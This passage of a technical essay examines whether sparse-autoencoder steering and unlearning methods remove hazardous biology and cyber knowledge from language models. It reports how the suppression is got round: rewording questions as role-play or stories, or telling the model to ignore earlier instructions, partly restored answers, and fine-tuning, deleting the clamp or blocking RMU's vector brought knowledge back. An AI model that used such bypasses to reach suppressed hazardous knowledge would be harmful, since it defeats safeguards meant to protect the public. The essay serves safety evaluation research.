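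The gate can make errors in both directions when a prompt mixes subjects. In the example with 35 firing tokens out of 100, adding 75 unrelated tokens lowers ρ to 35/175 = 0.20. The gate then stays closed and the model answers without suppression, whereas a static clamp would still act on the 35 tokens. The gate can also open on a harmless request, so someone who pastes in a biology abstract and asks only for a punctuation fix may get gibberish. Computing ρ over short stretches of text would catch a hazardous question inside a long harmless document, but checking more stretches also creates more chances for a false alarm.

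A threshold set on one kind of text may also fail on another. The distance between Wikipedia text and MMLU questions is 0.38, so their false-alarm rates can differ by at most 38 percentage points. A threshold with a 5% rate on Wikipedia could in principle have a rate as high as 43% on MMLU. The actual rate was evidently far lower, but users also write code, stories and text in other languages, and the rate could differ for each. The best threshold also depends on the latents. When Muhamed and colleagues chose latents by their labels and had no retain text, it was 0.6 for biology and 0.2 for computer security.

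Rewording a hazardous question can also weaken the latents' response to it. *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* reports that SAE steering at −200 lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy to 29.94%. Accuracy rose to between 33% and 42% when the researchers rewrote the questions as hypothetical scenarios, role-play or stories, or told the model to ignore earlier instructions. The test didn't use DSG, but DSG's gate could be vulnerable in the same way, because a long story around a question adds tokens on which no chosen latent fires.

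## Why the knowledge stays in the weights

SAE steering never changes a model's weights, so it can't remove knowledge from them, however large the coefficient. It can only suppress the knowledge, which means keeping it out of the model's answers while the weights still hold it. It is harder to say whether a steered model can still access the knowledge while its latents are clamped, or whether methods that do change the weights remove any knowledge.

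### What steering leaves unchanged

Let θ stand for the model's weights. Split the model at the steered layer, so that A_θ computes the residual stream up to that layer and B_θ computes the output from it. The unsteered model's output on a prompt x is

F(x) = B_θ(A_θ(x))

Steering inserts an extra step g between the two parts:

F_steered(x) = B_θ(g(A_θ(x)))

The argument then runs as follows:

1. The step g encodes the activations, clamps the chosen latents and passes the result on. It has its own settings, such as the SAE's weights and the steering coefficient, but it never writes to θ.
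2. Leaving g out gives B_θ(A_θ(x)), which is the original model's output. The match is exact and holds for every prompt.
3. A model that answers every prompt as the original did holds whatever knowledge the original held.

The weights of a steered model therefore hold everything they held before steering. Showing this requires no experiment, and it is true for any coefficient, whether the clamp is at −5 or −500.

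Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a formal definition of removal that leads to the same conclusion. Take a question that nobody could answer from general knowledge, such as whether the World Health Organization dates from 1948 or 1949. If an unlearning process has removed the answer, the final weights should not depend on which year is correct. Treat the answer as a random variable Y and write U(θ) for the weights after unlearning. Removal then means that

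I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. Steering leaves the weights alone, so U(θ) = θ and the mutual information stays what it was. Counting the SAE and the clamp as part of the model doesn't help, because adding a component to θ can't reduce what the whole reveals about Y.

Some definitions of unlearning exclude steering. *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (2024) defines unlearning as an update to the weights, after which neither fine-tuning nor probing should recover the information. Farrell and colleagues accept that their method changes only the output, and suggest that later work might extend it to the weights. Muhamed and colleagues warn that subtle traces of the knowledge might persist under their gated clamp, DSG, but all of the knowledge remains in the weights.

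It helps to picture where a model might store facts. Each transformer layer contains a feed-forward network, or MLP. Gur-Arieh, Suslik and colleagues (2025), in *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models*, write its output as

MLP(x) = Σ_i a_i v_i

Here x is the incoming vector, the v_i are fixed vectors in the weights, and a_i measures how strongly x activates each one. They cite earlier evidence that these networks work like memories, in which x is the query and the v_i hold the content. On this account, a clamp at layer 3 changes the queries that reach later layers but not the stored content. Removing the clamp restores the original queries, which retrieve the same facts.

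### Whether the steered model can still reach the knowledge

The argument above does not cover what the model can do while the clamp is on. A clamp might in principle make some knowledge unreachable during that time, so this has to be tested. *SAE Interventions are Unreliable* (Cui, Shen and Yang, June 2026) restored 90 of 91 suppressed WMDP-Bio answers with the clamp still in place.

Ordinary users can only send text, and the evidence about what they could recover is weaker. The rewording test in *Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* raised a steered model's accuracy to as much as 42%, but the unsteered model had scored only 37.59% on the original wording. Some rewordings may have made the questions easier. The test did not include the unsteered model, so it is hard to tell how much of the increase came from easier questions and how much from recovered knowledge.

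The same experiment also shows how badly a model can perform while its weights still hold its knowledge. Steering lowered MMLU accuracy from 56.83% to 35.79% and accuracy on school mathematics from 43.75% to zero. The model had not forgotten arithmetic, because switching the steering off would restore all the lost accuracy. For the same reason, a low score on WMDP is not good evidence that the weights have lost their knowledge of biology or computer security.

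### What this means for different deployments

When a developer serves a model through its own interface, users can't turn off the steering, so suppression may be enough if it holds up against their prompts. Deeb and Roger accept that, for some uses, making information hard enough to reach may be safe enough without removing it. But they add that developers tend to overestimate how well a model resists jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around its safeguards. The developer must also guard the weights as carefully as those of an unsteered model, since anyone who stole them would get the full knowledge.

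If a provider suppresses a subject by changing a model's weights and then lets customers fine-tune the model, their training can undo the change. Hu, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning or Obfuscating?*, found that training on public medical articles could lead an unlearned model to produce harmful knowledge again. The provider can avoid this by suppressing the subject after the customer's training instead. One of RMU's developers, commenting on *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow*, wrote that the team had mostly considered this arrangement. The provider would then have to run RMU again for every customer's model, whereas with steering it only has to switch the clamp on, provided the old SAE still fits the new activations.

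Muhamed and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs (passes through the data) on the WMDP-Bio test questions and tracking its accuracy on them. Some versions used DSG only at test time, while others ran it during fine-tuning, so that the clamp also affected the weight updates.

| Defence | WMDP-Bio accuracy over ten epochs |
|---|---|
| RMU before fine-tuning | Rose quickly and finally passed the fine-tuned base model |
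| DSG at test time | Rose slowly |
| RMU before fine-tuning and DSG at test time | Stayed near 25% throughout |
| DSG during fine-tuning | Near 25% for about six epochs, then rose |
| DSG during fine-tuning and at test time | Near 25% through epoch 7 |

The effect of steering lasted longer than that of RMU, which the team attributes to stable activations. Activation vectors before and after fine-tuning pointed in nearly the same direction and had similar lengths, so the same latents could still detect biology. Longer or more varied training might shift the activations further.

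The training data were the test questions themselves, so the experiment can't distinguish old knowledge from newly taught answers. But the RMU results are still evidence of suppression. Without DSG, the RMU-treated model learned to answer the questions during fine-tuning. With DSG switched on at test time, it scored near chance even though it had just trained on the answers, so its score was almost no indication of what its weights held.

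Using DSG during fine-tuning is a different defence because it affects the weights. The clamp was apparently off when this version was tested, since the team lists a separate version that also uses DSG at test time. If so, training with the clamp on damaged the model's ability to answer even with it off, and the argument from unchanged weights doesn't apply. Muhamed and colleagues suggest that the model had to build new circuits instead of reactivating suppressed knowledge, citing a much higher training loss on WMDP-Bio than on MMLU. But the loss would also be high if the clamp made biology text hard to process, whatever happened to the old circuits. Accuracy on MMLU also fell moderately in later epochs. The protection only delayed relearning, so a provider relying on it would need to limit how long customers can train.

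Steering offers no protection once a developer releases the weights, because anyone who downloads them can run the model without the SAE. Shipping the SAE and the clamp with the model helps little, since a user can delete the clamping step from the code. Ashuach et al. and Gur-Arieh et al. both give this as a reason to build the suppression into the weights.

Suppression may not satisfy a legal duty to delete data. *Suppression or Deletion* (Jang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) cites the "right to be forgotten" in the European Union's data protection law as one motive for machine unlearning. Steering leaves any personal information in the weights, so the provider keeps a copy for as long as it keeps the model. The experiments don't address whether a regulator would accept this. DSG also failed to reach the target range on MUSE's privacy measure, which is another reason for doubt.

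### Methods that change the weights

In defence of steering, there is good evidence that rival methods don't remove knowledge either. In July 2024, *Unlearning via RMU is mostly shallow* reported that blocking RMU's meaningless vector in Zephyr-7B recovered about 71% of the accuracy the model had lost on WMDP-Bio, bringing its accuracy there to roughly 54%, and about 45% of the accuracy lost on WMDP-Cyber.

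The rest of the lost accuracy did not come back. Arditi and Chughtai suggest that RMU repurposes some of the neurons that used to process hazardous text, but a preliminary check of this idea was inconclusive. The work took a few days and covered one model. It also used the original model to find the meaningless vector, so someone with only the RMU version could not find it the same way.

Three months later, Deeb and Roger published a broader test. They chose facts that were as independent as possible and divided them into two groups, T and V, so that learning the facts in T would not help the model guess those in V. After applying unlearning to both groups, they trained the model on T and measured its accuracy on V. If accuracy on V rises, the training has probably uncovered hidden knowledge instead of teaching it again.

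They used Llama 3 8B and four collections of facts: the years of twentieth-century events, MMLU questions, a version of WMDP without overlapping questions, and random birthdays of invented people. The model had learned the first three in its original training, and they taught it the birthdays by fine-tuning. In each run, T had 628 facts and V had 157. Unlearning used plain statements, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions, so an unlearning method could not succeed by making the model forget the facts in only one format.

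They measured the result with a recovery rate:

Recovery rate = (accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T) / (accuracy on V of the original model after training on T)

For facts from the original training, the recovery rate was at least 88% with all three methods tested: RMU, gradient ascent combined with training on retain text, and training on wrong answers. These figures come from settings that lowered retain accuracy by no more than 5%. On the historical years, most forgotten answers remained recoverable even when RMU was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%.

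The recovery rate somewhat overstates how much knowledge is recovered, because it counts correct guesses. Suppose the original model scores 70% on questions with four options. A model that had lost all the relevant knowledge would still score 25% by guessing, for a recovery rate of 36%. At a recovery rate of 88%, accuracy would be 61.6%, which is 81% of the original's advantage over guessing, so most of the knowledge would still have survived.

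On the invented birthdays, RMU again had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods stayed below 35%. A model that had never seen the birthdays reached at most 31.2% accuracy after training on T, which suggests that little of the forgotten information returned. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning adds facts in a superficial way that is easy to reverse. If they are right, experiments on TOFU's invented authors may make unlearning look more robust than it would be for knowledge from a model's original training.

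They also tried the test on a model in which they knew the facts were hidden. They taught it birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then applied unlearning only to the second half. Accuracy on the birthdays to be forgotten fell from 98% to 35%, even though the layers that had learned them were unchanged. Training on T raised accuracy back to 83%. The test can still miss hidden knowledge, particularly if a method hides each fact in a separate part of the network, so a low recovery rate does not prove that the knowledge is gone.

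A later paper, *Existing Large Language Model unlearning evaluations are inconclusive* (Feng, Xu and colleagues, 2025), showed that some recovery tests add substantial new information to the model. This criticism applies more to tests that train on the forgotten questions themselves, as Muhamed's did, than to Deeb and Roger's design. Another later paper, *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, tested whether models treated with six unlearning methods hide biology knowledge by refusing to answer. It found a clear refusal direction in only one checkpoint, so refusal does not seem to be the usual mechanism.

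In February 2026, Jang and colleagues used SAEs to examine 12 unlearning methods in image classifiers. They started from a vision transformer with broad prior training, fine-tuned it on small sets of images, and made it forget one class, such as birds. They then looked for latents specific to that class and compared their activations in the original and unlearned models. For each such latent j, they set the activation in the unlearned model to

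ĥ[j] = h_unl[j] + α(h_orig[j] − h_unl[j])

with α = 10. If the unlearned model could then recognise the class again, they concluded that the method had suppressed the information without deleting it. The table gives some of their results, with the highest restored accuracy among the three layers they tested.

| Method | Birds, before restoration | Birds, after | Gas pumps, before restoration | Gas pumps, after |
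|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCRUB | 6.0% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 95.9% |
| SalUn | 0.0% | 96.3% | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Selective synaptic dampening | 1.3% | 48.3% | 0.0% | 38.6% |
| EU-K, which resets layers | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Retraining without the class | 0.0% | 99.6% | 0.0% | 99.0% |

Eight of the 12 methods, including retraining, exceeded 80% on both classes. Retraining started from the same pretrained model, so Jang and colleagues conclude that general visual features from the earlier training had survived. But the result also raises doubts about the test, because the test takes the missing activations from the original model and amplifies them. If a latent has an activation of 3 in the original model and 1 in the unlearned one, the formula sets it to 21. Such a large increase might produce the answer "bird" even if the unlearned model could no longer recognise birds by itself. Applying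 the same change to pictures of other objects would show how often this happens.

A failed restoration is also ambiguous. EU-K may have deleted the information, or the reset may have left later layers unable to use the activations that the test supplied. The study is therefore suggestive evidence that most methods suppress information rather than delete it, and it tested image classes, not facts in a language model.

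So the reply is largely right about current methods, but steering still differs from them. Recovering knowledge from a model with changed weights requires training the model or studying its internals, and may bring back only part of the knowledge. Undoing steering brings back all of it without training or study. A method that changes the weights could also, in principle, remove the knowledge.

### Training the suppression into the weights

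Three methods use SAE latents to determine how to change the weights. CRISP fine-tunes a model until the unwanted latents stop activating. SSPU (SAE-Guided Subspace Projection Unlearning) is a variant of RMU that uses directions derived from an SAE. PISCES (Precise In-parameter Suppression for Concept Erasure) edits the MLP vectors directly.

| Method and model | Accuracy on the unwanted subject | Accuracy to preserve | Test of relearning |
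|---|---|---|---|
| CRISP, Llama-3.1-8B | WMDP-Bio: 68.3% to 30.9% | Harmless biology: 76.8% to 74.1% | None |
| SSPU, Gemma-2-2B | WMDP-Cyber: 37.6% to 23.9% | MMLU: 56.8% to 55.6% | Reworded prompts only |
| PISCES, Gemma-2-2B | Chosen concepts: 14.3% of original accuracy | MMLU: 97.2% of original accuracy | Yes |

Ashuach and colleagues presented CRISP in July 2026 at ACL, a conference on language processing. They first select latents that fire more often on hazardous text than on harmless text from the same field, keeping those whose total activation is at least three times as high. They then fine-tune the model with LoRA, which trains small additions to the weight matrices instead of the matrices themselves. Training minimises a weighted sum of three losses:

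L = α·L_unlearn + β·L_retain + γ·L_coherence

The unlearning loss lowers the selected latents on hazardous text:

L_unlearn = E_t E_i [f_i(h_t) + λ·m_t]

Here f_i(h_t) is the activation of selected latent i on token t, m_t is the mean activation of all latents on that token, and λ is the weight on that mean. The retention loss is the squared distance between the new and original models' residual streams on harmless text. The coherence loss is the same distance at the final layer, measured on 20 short passages about topics close to the unwanted subject, such as how vaccines work. It is meant to keep the model's writing fluent. The researchers set β to 0.99 and both α and γ to 0.01.

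On Llama-3.1-8B, CRISP suppressed more hazardous biology knowledge than RMU, which left WMDP-Bio accuracy at 34.5%. CRISP also preserved more harmless biology knowledge (74.1% against 67.8%). The model's writing on the subject was more fluent after CRISP (0.77 out of 2) than after RMU (0.56), but still noticeably less fluent than the original model's (1.24).

SAE activations can't be negative, so CRISP can at most train the selected latents down to zero. This seems to conflict with Farrell's finding that zeroing a latent had no effect, but Farrell zeroed one latent at one layer, whereas CRISP lowered latents at 13 layers of Llama. The weight changes that lower these latents may also alter other parts of the residual stream.

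None of this shows that CRISP removes the knowledge. The unlearning loss depends only on what the SAE detects, so training could satisfy it by moving information into the SAE's reconstruction error. CRISP also trains only early layers, between the third and the ninth, so any facts stored in later MLPs remain there. A developer would have to merge the LoRA additions into the weights before release, because leaving out a separate LoRA file would restore the original model exactly, just as turning off steering does. Ashuach and colleagues acknowledge that residual information may persist, and they leave resistance to extraction for future work. Deeb and Roger's test would be a natural next step because it doesn't depend on the SAE.

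SSPU starts by ranking latents according to their squared activations, as DSG does. The decoder directions of the most relevant latents span a "relevant" subspace, and those of the latents least active on the forget set span an "irrelevant" one. Training then minimises

L = ‖h_forget − c‖² + α‖h_retain − h_original‖² + λ‖δ_⊥‖²

The first two terms are the same as in RMU, except that SSPU chooses the target vector c at random from the irrelevant subspace. The last term penalizes δ_⊥, the part of the weight change outside the relevant subspace, and so concentrates the changes on directions linked to the subject.

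*Model Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder Subspace Guided Projections* reports lower WMDP-Cyber accuracy for SSPU (23.91%) than for RMU (27.13%). Both are close to the 25% expected from guessing. SSPU's accuracy stayed at or below 25% when the researchers reworded the questions, so it withstood reworded prompts better than ordinary steering did. But its training target is still a long vector unrelated to the subject, and blocking such a vector brought back much of the knowledge RMU had suppressed. The rewording test can't show whether blocking the vector would also bring back knowledge suppressed by SSPU. The method also builds its two subspaces separately, so they may not be perpendicular, and c may contain some of the directions it is supposed to avoid.

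A low score after this kind of training can be misleading. In *Auditing Post-Training Unlearning in Diffusion Language Models using Sparse Autoencoders* (November 2026), Seo and Kim adapted SSPU to LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which writes by gradually filling in masked text. At a strong setting, WMDP-Cyber accuracy fell from 43.03% to 26.82% and MMLU accuracy from 64.61% to 60.34%. Asked to write answers instead of choosing between options, the model returned nothing for 91 of 100 security prompts. Suppressing random directions left 90 responses empty but lowered WMDP-Cyber accuracy only to 32.36%. The choice of directions therefore mattered for multiple-choice accuracy, but the model's failure to write answers is no evidence that the knowledge was removed.

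PISCES comes closest to editing stored content. Gur-Arieh and colleagues use an SAE trained on MLP outputs. They multiply each latent's decoder direction by the matrix that turns activations into token scores, and look for latents that strongly raise or lower the scores of words related to a concept such as Harry Potter or guns. After checking the candidates by hand, they apply the SAE's encoder to the MLP vectors v_i themselves, which is reasonable because an MLP's output is a weighted sum of these vectors.

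Let m_i be the strength of a chosen latent in vector v_i, and M the highest strength in any vector of that layer. PISCES edits every vector for which m_i is at least the threshold τM, where τ is between 0 and 1. It sets the latent's strength to −μM, where μ acts as a steering coefficient, then decodes the result and writes the new vector into the weights. For example, if M = 4, τ = 0.5 and μ = 1, the threshold is 2, so a vector with a strength of 3 is edited and its strength becomes −4. If an input activates this vector at 2, the vector's contribution along the latent's direction changes from 6 to −8.

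The edit is thus a form of negative steering built into the weights. It overwrites the selected vectors' original strengths along the chosen direction, which destroys some information, but information about the concept may remain in other directions, in vectors below the threshold, or outside the MLPs. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) contrasts PISCES with methods that mainly suppress outputs, because PISCES changes the parameters associated with the concept. Changing those parameters is necessary for removal but not sufficient.

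Of the three, only PISCES includes a relearning test. On Gemma-2-2B, further training raised accuracy on the supposedly erased concepts from 21.8% to 79.4% for RMU and from 15.0% to 85.4% for ELM, another fine-tuning method. Accuracy recovered less for MEMIT, a fact-editing method, rising from 16.1% to 52.1%. But MEMIT had also reduced MMLU accuracy to 56.9% of the original, so low recovery can partly reflect general damage to the model.

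Gur-Arieh and colleagues report that PISCES was 28% to 38% more robust to relearning than competing methods. It preserved 97.2% of MMLU accuracy, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain the advantage. However, relearning mostly reversed the suppression from the competing methods, so a model could be this much more robust and still relearn a good deal. Facts about a single concept also tend to be related, which makes it hard to tell whether training uncovered old knowledge or helped the model infer the answers.
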